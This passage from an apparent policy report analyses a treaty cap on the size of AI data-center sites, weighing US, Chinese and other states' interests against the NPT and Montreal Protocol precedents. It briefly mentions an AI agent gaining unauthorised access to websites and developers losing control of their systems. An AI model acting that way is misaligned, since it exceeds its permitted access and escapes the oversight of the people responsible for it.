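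Japan also depended less on the other treaty parties than China would. It made its own guns, armour and ships, so once it left the treaty it could build as much as it could afford. If China left an AI treaty before about 2030, it would still be short of memory and advanced chips, and the United States could keep restricting both. Withdrawal would therefore gain China less than it gained Japan, at least at first.

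## What the United States and China would gain and give up

Neither the United States nor China has publicly asked for a cap on AI sites. American officials oppose any slowdown because they think whoever leads in AI will win everything that matters. Chinese officials don't seem to have discussed site size, but they object to what they see as American attempts to hold China back. Both countries could still gain from a uniform cap near the size of today's largest sites. The United States would keep China from using extra power to make up for weaker chips, and China would keep the largest American sites from growing much bigger.

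### What the two governments have agreed

In September 2026, the two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, both concerned with AI risks and accidents. The published terms don't mention computing capacity. The American version is in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI), and includes a promise of another exchange by November.

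Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report such incidents. Neither would have to tell the other how large its AI sites are.

In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said that advances in AI would create a need "to engage in new areas of risk management", The Straits Times reported. That wording leaves room for a wider agenda, but he made no commitment to slow development. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

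Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi also called for coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) points out that Beijing's account gave no timeline for the plan and did not mention chip controls. The new American rule on rented computing took effect the same day, despite objections from China's foreign and commerce ministries.

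Neither government appears to have announced any limit on AI development by 24 November. The two presidents will probably meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### The American case for and against a cap

Trump said at a press conference on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins" and that the two countries could establish safeguards together (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Bessent said in September that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

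Bessent also rejected a pause, arguing that "the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that Chinese cooperation might or might not change his mind. Trump's comments suggest Chinese cooperation would make little difference to him. After the September summit, he said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

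#### For a cap

American officials have not argued for a cap near the size of existing sites, so the American case for one is inferred here from the country's interests. Under a 1,300 MW cap, no American owner would have to close anything. The United States would give up some growth, but the cap would stop China from using more power to match the largest American sites, which is China's best way to match them before its chips improve.

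Treasury Secretary Bessent's comments suggest that now is a good time for the United States to bargain. In May, he said he didn't think there would be talks if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In June, he told the Economic Club of New York that China was willing to talk because the United States led, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026). He concluded that America must keep its lead. But if he is right about China's motives, Washington could probably get better terms today than in 2030, when Huawei might be making enough chips to fill several sites as large as Colossus 2.

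Many Americans also dislike data centers, and state lawmakers are introducing restrictions on them at a record pace. A facility cap might make this conflict worse. A developer that could no longer build one 2,263 MW site would look for two smaller ones and need permission from two communities. Trump says he won't let American companies build data centers abroad, so both sites would have to be in the United States.

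#### Against a cap

The main loss would be the American lead in construction, because a 1,300 MW ceiling would cut 2,601 MW from the largest planned American sites and nothing from the known Chinese projects.

The American lead in construction may also be the hardest for China to close. Bessent said in April that American AI was only three to six months ahead, according to the Miami Herald, though Trump claimed in September that the lead was at least a year. American agencies accuse Chinese developers of catching up through "distillation", training a model on the outputs of a better one. China's Commerce Ministry calls the accusations groundless and says many AI companies use the technique, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). A cap on buildings would slow American construction, where the lead is large, but it would not restrict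 distillation, and China would remain free to close the smaller gap in models.

Some former officials also distrust the way China negotiates. A Los Angeles Times article from May describes a pattern in which China wins concessions by claiming to be behind. It cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and cybersecurity talks under President Obama, both of which led to agreements that the U.S. government later thought had disadvantaged American companies.

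Whether a cap is a good deal for the United States depends mostly on which danger seems greater. If the main danger is a Chinese lead, a cap is a bad deal, because the United States would give up a lot of construction while China would be restrained very little. But if the main danger is that developers will lose control of their own systems, Americans would benefit from a limit on American sites even if China gave up nothing, because a system that its developers can't control is most likely to appear first at the largest sites.

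### The Chinese case for and against a cap

The Chinese Foreign Ministry gave its clearest response to calls for a slowdown on 14 September, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking companies to pace AI development. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and called for "open and inclusive development" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026).

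Guo did not reject every limit. Amodei had also argued for continued restrictions on chip sales to China, and Chinese commentary attacked that argument. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked how safety cooperation would look to Beijing if the United States kept restricting China's access to computing.

A post by the state broadcaster CCTV gives some idea of what China would want. According to the Center for American Progress, the post set two conditions for talks with the United States. The talks should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and Washington should show that any rules work equally well against its own companies. A uniform ceiling would easily meet the second condition, since a cap of either 500 or 1,000 MW would currently bind only American sites. It might not meet the first, because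 a 1,300 MW site used only to answer customers' questions looks more like competition than a threat.

#### For a cap

The arguments for China to accept a ceiling are also inferred. A ceiling of 1,300 MW would narrow the gap between the two countries' largest sites, because American companies could no longer use their much greater wealth to build larger ones. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times in May that OpenAI was valued at nearly $800 billion, while leading publicly traded Chinese companies were worth about $20 billion.

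China might also care less about enormous training sites. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says the country is concentrating on using AI throughout its economy, for example in manufacturing and robotics. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, doubts that China cares so little about the most advanced systems. He thinks it is behind because it lacks computing power, and notes that the heads of its top laboratories have complained about the shortage.

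The Center for American Progress suggests another motive for Beijing. It thinks Chinese leaders probably worry more about an uncontrollable model from an American company than a Chinese one, and that a rogue system causing chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. If so, slowing the largest American sites would have some value to Beijing even if no Chinese company benefited.

#### Against a cap

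China has plenty of electricity, and its companies plan sites of a gigawatt or more. A ceiling of 1,300 MW would allow a one-gigawatt site, but a ceiling of 500 MW would stop even the 700 MW project at Ulanqab. A ceiling in megawatts would also leave American export controls in place, so Chinese companies would face both an American limit on their chips and a treaty limit on the power they could use to compensate.

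That would confirm a suspicion that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, saw in Chinese officials. He told the Los Angeles Times that they naturally viewed any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. People who attended talks in Geneva in 2024 said the Chinese delegation quickly changed the subject from runaway AI to export controls.

Beijing would probably object most strongly to a national freeze, because limits based on existing sites would favor the country that already has more. Global Times' coverage of Trump's press conference includes a similar argument about nuclear weapons, that three-way talks would be neither fair nor realistic because China's arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A uniform ceiling would be easier to defend in China because it would give both countries the same limit.

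### Proposals that bear on a bargain

#### A limit on new gigawatts

In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, published in Continuations, the investor Albert Wenger suggests a negotiated slowdown. The United States and China would limit how many gigawatts of new data centers they build nationally, but not the size of any one site. They would declare sites above a gigawatt, keep records of chips and memory, and admit inspectors.

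Wenger argues that every developer would be better off if they all slowed down together. No company can slow down alone without falling behind, but together they could save money while customers caught up with what current models can do. He adds that China would gain time to build domestic demand, and the United States would gain time to fix its energy policy. He accepts that the stock market would probably fall.

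His proposal gives no numbers, and the split between the two countries would decide who gained. As an illustration, suppose the known sites compared earlier, with 4,419 MW in the United States and 560 MW in China, were each country's whole stock:

| Rule for adding 6,000 MW | United States adds (MW) | China adds (MW) | Resulting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2.1 to 1 |
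| Shares in proportion to existing sites | 5,325 | 675 | 7.9 to 1 |

The United States would have good reason to reject the first rule, and China would have good reason to reject the second. A limit set in gigawatts also wouldn't stop owners from replacing their chips, so it would slow computing growth by less than Wenger hopes.

#### Pacing through talks

Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress recommended that the two governments discuss moderating the speed of AI development. It suggested five first steps, none of which was a limit on sites. By late November the governments had clearly taken one step by agreeing on an emergency channel. They had partly taken another by promising further meetings, but without publicly committing to discuss pacing. They had not published a definition of a "genuine security threat", a joint commitment to share safety research, or a joint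 statement on loss of control.

The organisation argues that talks require only that each side sees a danger to itself, not that the two trust each other. That is a good reason to start talking, but a facility cap would also require each side to believe that the other was obeying it.

#### Unequal constraints

Chris McGuire wants agreements that would place "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) quote him and disagree in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They want the two countries to exchange technical knowledge regularly, without either restraining itself in return for a concession. Their model is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a policy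 each country would have followed anyway.

A facility cap could hardly come about that way. The nuclear statement required neither country to give up anything it wanted, but a 1,300 MW ceiling would force American companies to redesign their five largest projects. They would be unlikely to do so unless China accepted a limit too.

McGuire's idea allows for a bargain, but a uniform ceiling near the size of existing sites would at first do the opposite of what he seems to want, since only American companies would have to change their plans. A freeze, or a low cap that exempts existing sites, would restrict China more but fail CCTV's test of equal treatment. McGuire doesn't seem to expect much soon. He said after the September summit that its results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

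#### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in 2026, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States until Congress passed laws on the safety of AI products, workers' share of the gains, and the effects of data centers on communities and the environment. The bill would apply regardless of what other countries did, but its opening section cites Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as willing to support a slowdown or pause if other countries joined in.

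Under the bill, other countries' laws would affect only exports. The bill would forbid the export of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. The ban would begin as soon as the bill became law, so other countries would need laws that the United States had not yet passed. Very few could meet that condition, so exports for AI data centers would largely stop.

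Under the bill, China would lose Nvidia chips while the United States stopped building. Chinese companies could still build with Huawei's chips, so China would gain ground in construction without promising anything. The ban on upgrades would also stop American owners from gaining computing power by replacing old chips, which a cap in megawatts would allow. The bill has little chance under the present administration and will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027.

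### Level, unit and date

The preferences below are inferred from each country's sites, chips and building plans. Neither government has stated them.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Level of a uniform ceiling | At least 1,300 MW, and ideally above the 2,263 MW planned in Wisconsin | About 700 to 1,000 MW, which would spare Ulanqab and bind the largest American sites |
| Unit | Megawatts, so that better chips still add computing | H100e, so that extra power can make up for weaker chips |
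| Baseline date, if existing sites are exempt | Now, to exclude Chinese projects, or mid-2028, to include American ones | Early 2028 or later, once Ulanqab is complete |

The date would matter less for a national freeze measured in power. By 2028 the five largest planned American sites would have 9,101 MW and the three known Chinese sites 1,220 MW, a ratio of 7.5 to 1, compared with 7.9 to 1 today. The ratio in computing could widen by then if American chips kept improving faster than Chinese ones. After 2028, China might gain from further delay. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect American restrictions to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, and if they are right, a baseline set in the 2030s would suit China much better.

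China could accept a limit on the size of its sites in exchange for looser US export controls, much as Japan accepted a lower naval tonnage in 1922 in return for a promise about Pacific bases. This would address the complaint that Chinese officials actually make. But MacCarthy and Schonander oppose bargaining with chip access, McGuire wants export controls kept out of safety talks, and Trump has offered at most older chips. Beijing may not value those highly, since it has been holding up imports of H200s that Washington had approved. It would probably prefer the memory and manufacturing equipment needed to make its own chips, a concession the United States could not easily take back.

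The two countries could also agree to exempt the largest American sites until, say, 2030, after which every site would have to meet the same cap. American owners would have several years to use what they had built, and China would have a definite date for equal treatment. The risk for China is that the United States might withdraw from the treaty just before the exemption ended.

A third option is to limit power and computing together. With limits of 1,300 MW and 3 million H100e, American companies could at most roughly double the computing at Colossus 2, and Chinese companies could not make up for weak chips by building larger sites. Each side would give up its own way of getting ahead. This trade wouldn't require changing export controls, so it may be the easiest of the three to negotiate. It would be the hardest to verify, because inspectors would have to go inside the sites and identify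 the chips.

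## Whether states without large sites would accept the baseline

No government outside the United States and China seems to have taken a public position on a facility cap. Judging by their plans and by how they treated earlier treaties, most would probably accept a single ceiling near the size of today's largest sites. Few would willingly accept a national freeze or an exemption for existing sites, because nearly all the sites that would benefit are American. A cap could start without most of these states, because the United States and a few suppliers control the chips they would need to fill a giant site. More of them would have to join as that control weakened.

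### What these states are planning

Some states without one of the largest sites are planning sites of a gigawatt (1,000 MW) or more. Others want a smaller national capacity, enough for their own researchers, companies and public services. The rest have neither kind of plan.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which estimates AI computing by region, lists thirteen announced projects of at least a gigawatt each, totaling 23.6 GW, in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. It also predicts gigawatt sites in France and Portugal. Many of these projects are only announcements, and some will probably never open.

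According to *Geopolitical realignment and the Global South AI divide* (2026), an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, 32 countries have specialised AI data centers, and Latin America and Africa together have less than 3 percent of the world's computing capacity. About a quarter of the world's people live in those two regions.

#### India

India has three of the thirteen projects, one of 3 GW and two of 1 GW. Google announced a gigawatt-scale site at Visakhapatnam in October 2025, so an American company may own much of what India hosts.

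The government's own programme is far smaller. Kumari reports in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* that by July 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had allocated 9.3 million GPU-hours and chosen 20 Indian model proposals to support. If those GPUs are about as fast as an H100, Colossus 2 could supply the whole allocation in a little over six hours.

In September, unnamed sources in India's IT ministry said they saw no reason for India to pause its research, because India is not at the frontier (Business Standard, *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications*, 2026). A 1,300 MW ceiling would not restrict that research, so we can't infer from their remark how India would vote on one.

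#### France and the European Union

France has the most ambitious plans in Europe. Europe 2031 projects that European computing will grow from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031, with France holding 37 percent of the 2031 total, or nearly 8 GW. A campus planned at Fouju, near Paris, is due to reach 1.4 GW.

The EU's own programme is slower and less ambitious. The European Commission wants to support several "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The Abilene site in Texas ran that many on a little over 200 MW at the end of 2025, so a gigafactory would fit easily under a 500 MW cap. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that the Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but that nobody had started building a year later. It also estimates that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers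 together had less computing power than New Carlisle.

#### Brazil

Brazil has announced projects of 1.5 and 1 GW. Its government also wants public computing capacity, and its 2024 AI plan includes a supercomputer meant to rank among the world's five most powerful. A cap that kept everyone else's machines small would make that ranking easier to achieve.

#### Kenya

Kenya has no large AI site. In 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a geothermal-powered data center at Olkaria, with a first phase of 100 MW and possible growth to 1 GW. The project's progress since then is unclear.

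The full gigawatt would equal about 40 percent of Kenya's peak electricity demand. If the site cost the $37.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE, it would take roughly a quarter of Kenya's annual economic output. Kenya is therefore for now among the states with no realistic plan for a very large site, but the announcement shows how quickly a foreign company could change that.

### What their governments have asked for

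The official texts are mostly about access to computing rather than a cap. A government that wants more computing might welcome a limit on the biggest sites because it would restrain the leading countries, or oppose any limit because it hopes to build such a site itself.

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency endorsed a declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The endorsers included India, France, Brazil and Kenya, as well as the United States and China. They recognised the importance of affordable "access to AI resources" for all countries and took note of a voluntary charter on the subject. They didn't promise anyone a particular amount of computing or discuss a maximum size for AI sites.

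The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, with delegations from 163 countries. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs' summary lists computing power among the persistent divides that determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) describes calls for more investment in computing and lists the next meeting for May 2027 in New York.

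In July 2025, the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, agreed on a statement calling for AI governance that would respect sovereignty and address the needs of all countries, "especially those of the Global South". When they met again in New Delhi in September 2026, they asked for access and safety but not for any restraint on the most advanced systems, according to *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (MK, 2026).

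The G77, a much larger bloc of developing countries, rejected "technological monopolies" in a declaration at Havana in 2023. Diplomats could quote that phrase to oppose a freeze, which would protect the present leaders, or to support a uniform ceiling, which would restrain them. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy concentrates on building skills, data and infrastructure. African governments meeting in Kigali the next year proposed a $60 billion fund for AI. Neither African text proposes limiting the size of sites.

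Two newer initiatives say more about alignments than about caps:

- In July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Mail & Guardian's *How Waico is democratising AI* (2026), an article very favourable to China, lists Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia among them. Xiong (2026), in *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules*, adds Brazil, South Africa and Malaysia, though the outlet is partisan.
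- In September, 22 political leaders endorsed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", launched by Finland and Norway. The leaders of Kenya, South Africa, Canada and Germany signed, while those of the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the initial list, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

The call comes closest of these texts to a treaty with limits. Its signatories want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. They don't propose a threshold for buildings, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that they don't outright suggest a slowdown either. Still, a government that has asked for international verification would find it awkward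 to object later to inspection in principle.

### What each design would cost them

The table shows how the designs would apply to states at different stages. The first cell gives a range because it is unclear whether developers' figures include cooling and other overheads.

| | Uniform ceiling of 1,300 MW | Uniform ceiling of 500 MW | National freeze | Existing-site exemption, cap of 500 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
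| States planning gigawatt sites | 4 to 6 of the 13 projects must split | All 13 must split | Nearly all planned capacity | All 13 must split, while five American sites stay whole |
| States wanting smaller capacity | Nothing | Little or nothing | Most planned growth | Little capacity, but unequal status |
| States with neither | Nothing now | Nothing now | Almost any future AI site | Nothing now, but unequal status |

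India's 3 GW project would have to be split into two or three sites under the higher ceiling. Brazil's 1.5 GW project might fit unchanged, since overheads of 20 percent would leave 1,250 MW for computing. The Fouju campus might also fit. A 500 MW ceiling is much more demanding. If the announced figures are all IT power, India would need ten sites for the 5 GW it now plans to put on three.

#### Reasons to accept

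A high uniform ceiling would restrict states without large sites very little, while stopping the largest American sites from growing. This reason to accept the ceiling is strongest for states that want a smaller national capacity. A 200 MW European gigafactory would have less than a tenth of the power that Microsoft plans in Wisconsin, but about a sixth of the power of the largest site allowed under a 1,300 MW ceiling.

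States planning gigawatt sites would get a similar benefit, but complying would cost them more. Splitting a project means finding another grid connection and possibly getting another permit. This can delay the project, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think delay matters more than the price of electricity. In their financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data center about $550 million over its life, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. An owner who had to redesign a half-planned campus would have good reason to complain, though one who had not yet chosen the land would lose much less.

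Accepting the baseline would not immediately require Kenya and most other states to give anything up. How much they would expect to gain depends on whether they believe that very large sites are dangerous. If a system trained in Texas could cause harm everywhere, a state with no sites would benefit from the limit as much as any other.

A cap could also hurt states that import AI. With fewer very large sites, the models they buy could improve more slowly or cost more. CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’* quotes Ravi Venkatesan, who runs an Indian research institute, as saying that for most of India's workforce "the risk is too little diffusion, not too much". He was discussing slower adoption in India, but a government that shares his worry might be reluctant to support a limit that delays better products from abroad.

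Brazilian or EU officials who wanted the cap to narrow the gap in total computing with the United States would probably be disappointed, because American companies could still build more sites.

#### Reasons to refuse

MK supports a temporary pause but warns that, without wider access to AI, a pause would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy". This is clearly true of a national freeze, and of the largest sites under an exemption for existing sites.

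This is much less true of a uniform ceiling at 1,300 MW. Under it, India could build a site as large as any in the United States, if it could get the chips and the money. The ceiling would prevent India from building a 3,000 MW site in 2035, but the same limit would apply to every other country.

A low uniform cap would favor companies that have already trained large models, even if it applied equally to every site. Suppose the treaty limited every site to 100 MW. American owners would have to divide or dismantle their largest sites, but could keep the models they had already trained there. A Brazilian company starting later would have to train its first comparable model within the limit. Better algorithms might make that possible after some years, unless the treaty also restricted research on them. If the cap were very low, latecomers would therefore want some access to existing models.

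By accepting the baseline, states with no plans for a large site would give up an option that is hard to value. Grigorian (2026) argues in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that public debt leaves many of them little room for expensive AI industrial policies. The right to build a $38 billion site is worth little to a government that couldn't finance one in the next decade. It could still matter a great deal to a state with cheap power and a rich foreign partner, as the Olkaria project suggests.

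### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best-known cutoff date in arms control is in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964. All other members had to join as non-nuclear states, regardless of what they might be able to build later.

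The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after the dividing date, so no state could qualify by rushing a test. It was also easy to check whether a state had tested by that date, because other governments can detect a nuclear explosion, whereas people could argue for years about whether a hall of servers was running on a given day.

#### What the other states received

Non-nuclear members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Under Article VI, all members agreed to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

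The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty wasn't permanent at first. Members could hold a review conference every five years, and after 25 years they had to decide how long to extend the treaty. This gave the non-nuclear states some leverage, which they used in 1995 to obtain a set of principles on disarmament and a stronger review process. They then agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. The nuclear states still have their weapons, and other members have complained about this at most review conferences since.

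Many governments wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of their neighbours' hands, which was a better reason to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than anything in its text. To get their neighbours to give up nuclear weapons, they had to do the same. American allies also had American protection.

#### Why India refused

India wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to limit the nuclear powers too, including by ending their production of more weapons, and it considered the final text discriminatory. It also had a border dispute with China, which had defeated it in a war in 1962 and which the treaty recognised as a nuclear-weapon state. India never signed, and it tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998.

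India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Supplier countries then formed a group to restrict nuclear exports, and India had great difficulty buying reactors and fuel for three decades. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, at American urging, without requiring it to join the treaty. An Indian negotiator could conclude that staying outside a treaty does a country harm, but that a large country may eventually get better terms by waiting.

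India has accepted arms control before. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same ban to every member, then declared its stockpile and finished destroying it in 2009. India is therefore more likely to object to an exemption based on a past date than to a uniform ceiling.

#### Who joined, and when

The NPT has 191 members, counting North Korea, whose withdrawal some members don't recognise. Only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined. Unequal rules can therefore attract almost every state, though the NPT took years to reach this membership.

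| State | Position in the NPT | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Non-nuclear | 1970 |
| France | Nuclear, under the 1967 date | 1992 |
| Brazil | Non-nuclear | 1998 |
| India | Would have been non-nuclear | Never |

Kenya, which had no nuclear programme, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at once, while Brazil, which had a serious one, stayed out for three decades. France also waited, even though the treaty's cutoff date allowed it to join as a nuclear-weapon state. A facility cap with an exemption might attract members in a similar order, with states that have no plans for large AI sites signing first and those with the largest plans holding out.

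However, a cap would lack some of the NPT's attractions. Brazil doesn't fear an AI data center in Argentina the way it might fear an Argentine bomb. AI sites also earn money and run ordinary services, so they are harder to give up than a weapon nobody intends to use.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Rich countries, which had used most of the chemicals, had to cut first. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kg per person a year could delay its cuts by ten years.

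The two groups also had different baselines. For the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), rich countries measured their cuts from their use in 1986, while developing countries later measured theirs from their average use in 1995 to 1997, subject to the per-person limit. Developing countries could therefore increase their use for several years before the treaty restrained it.

| | Rich countries | Developing countries |
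|---|---|---|
| Baseline for CFCs | 1986 | 1995 to 1997 |
| Freeze | 1989 | 1999 |
| End of most use | 1996 | 2010 |

Delay alone didn't satisfy India and China, which stayed out until the members agreed in London in 1990 to create a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund began with $160 million for its first three years, and its budget was to rise to $240 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing and rich countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee.

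The treaty also put pressure on countries to join by barring members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members. A country that refused to join risked losing both supplies and customers. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

The NPT and the Montreal Protocol both restricted India from doing things that other countries had already started doing. India refused to join the NPT, which made the difference between those countries and the rest permanent, but it joined the Montreal Protocol once it had a later deadline and help with the cost. This suggests that India objects more to lasting inequality than to limits, though one country's conduct is thin evidence, and bombs and refrigerants raise very different questions of security.

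Copying the ten-year delay for developing countries into a facility cap could undermine the cap. Ten more years of modest CFC use in India did only a little extra damage because the damage depended on the world total, but a single 3,000 MW site could defeat the purpose of a facility cap. If developing countries could build such sites until 2037, American companies would have a strong reason to put their largest projects there.

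### Terms that could be offered to latecomers

The table compares six possible terms. The numbers are illustrative and use the estimates for existing sites, with a starting ceiling of 1,300 MW.

| Term | What it would cost | Whom it would probably satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling | The five largest American plans lose 2,601 MW; 4 to 6 projects elsewhere must split | India and Brazil on principle; most states with smaller plans |
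| Room for latecomers | The leaders accept a limit on their number of sites or chips that others don't face | States planning gigawatt sites |
| Review date | The leaders lose certainty about the future; everyone has to renegotiate | States that may want large sites later |
| Reductions by the leaders | 1,919 MW at five American sites, if the ceiling falls to 500 MW | India, Brazil and others that dislike a fixed hierarchy |
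| Guaranteed access to computing | About $12 billion to build capacity equal to 1 percent of the world's | States with small plans or none |
| Payment | Depends on what the fund covers | States with little money, and owners who must redesign |

#### Equal ceilings and room for latecomers

An equal ceiling is the easiest term to offer because it requires no fund or separate class of members. It also lets every government tell its public that their country faces the same limit as the United States.

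It is safer to let latecomers add sites or chips than to let them build larger sites. For example, the treaty could limit the United States and China to their present numbers of sites above 500 MW and allow every other member two, with no site anywhere exceeding 1,300 MW. India could then catch up without anyone building a larger site than exists today. The United States would have to accept a limit on the number of its sites as well as their size, and it would want some assurance that its own companies weren't simply moving abroad.

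#### Review dates and reductions

MK suggests a fixed review date for a pacing agreement. The most important detail is what happens if the review fails. If the agreement then lapses, states that want better terms can threaten to let it expire. If it continues unchanged, the states it favours can wait out the conference. The NPT has worked this way since 1995.

A review after 25 years would also be far too late for AI, because the record for power at a single site has been doubling every ten months. Five years is probably the longest interval that latecomers could take seriously, and much would change even in that time.

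The leaders could promise reductions by set dates, which would be a firmer commitment than the NPT's duty to negotiate. A ceiling that started at 1,300 MW and fell to 500 MW in 2032 would shrink the largest American sites and leave the European gigafactories unaffected. But it would force India, Brazil and South Korea to split up any gigawatt projects they had finished by then. States with big plans may be less keen on reductions once they realise that an equal rule would shrink their own sites too.

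#### Access and payment

Guaranteed access to computing power would help states that can't build large sites. If the world has about 32 million H100e, 1 percent of that is 320,000, which would need about 320 MW at the usual 1 kW each. At Ulanqab's estimated cost of $38 million per megawatt, this capacity would cost about $12 billion, not counting electricity. Running all year, the chips would supply 2.8 billion chip-hours, about 300 times what the IndiaAI Mission had allocated by July.

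Where this capacity stood and who could turn it off would matter a lot. A country that only rents computing time in Virginia could lose it in a dispute with the US government. The NPT is a warning, because it promised peaceful nuclear technology but left suppliers free to decide what they would sell. Sites in several member countries, under a committee like the one that runs the Montreal Protocol's fund, would be a better guarantee. A Mail & Guardian article on the AI divide warns that even a country that hosts data centers gains little if foreigners own the processing power.

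The Montreal fund could calculate its payments from the extra cost of replacing one chemical with another. Under a 1,300 MW ceiling, payments for a few projects could be calculated in a similar way, from the cost of an extra grid connection or a second set of permits. Kenya would have no such costs, so paying it would mean compensating it for giving up a site it might never have built, and negotiators have no good way to price that. Funding for access to computing would be easier to justify to the countries paying.

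No single term satisfies everyone, but an equal ceiling with a five-year review and a modest amount of guaranteed access to computing looks like the smallest package with a fair chance of wide membership. It would give India and Brazil equal status and Kenya access it could use, but it would do little for a government that mainly wants to overtake the leaders in total computing.

### Whose consent the cap would need

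The cap could not work without the United States, which has the five largest known sites and most of the money. Its biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion this year on building computing clusters, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. China's consent is nearly as important because China has its own chip industry and an American government is unlikely to accept limits unless China does too.

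The next most important governments are those of the chip suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the chips' finest features. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory. Each of these governments could weaken the cap by letting its companies supply sites outside the treaty. China would not sign beside Taiwan as an equal state, but Taiwan could align its export rules with the treaty without signing it.

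South Korea has unusual bargaining power because it makes a part that every large site needs and has projects of 3 GW and 1 GW. The Netherlands matters for a similar reason, and gives the EU more influence than its share of computing would suggest.

A third set of states could host a giant site if someone sold them the chips. The Gulf states have capital and power, and Canada and Norway have power and stable governments. A lack of chips would stop them, at least while the present suppliers cooperate, but construction speed wouldn't. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center in the UAE takes about 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States, not counting any delay from the war with Iran.

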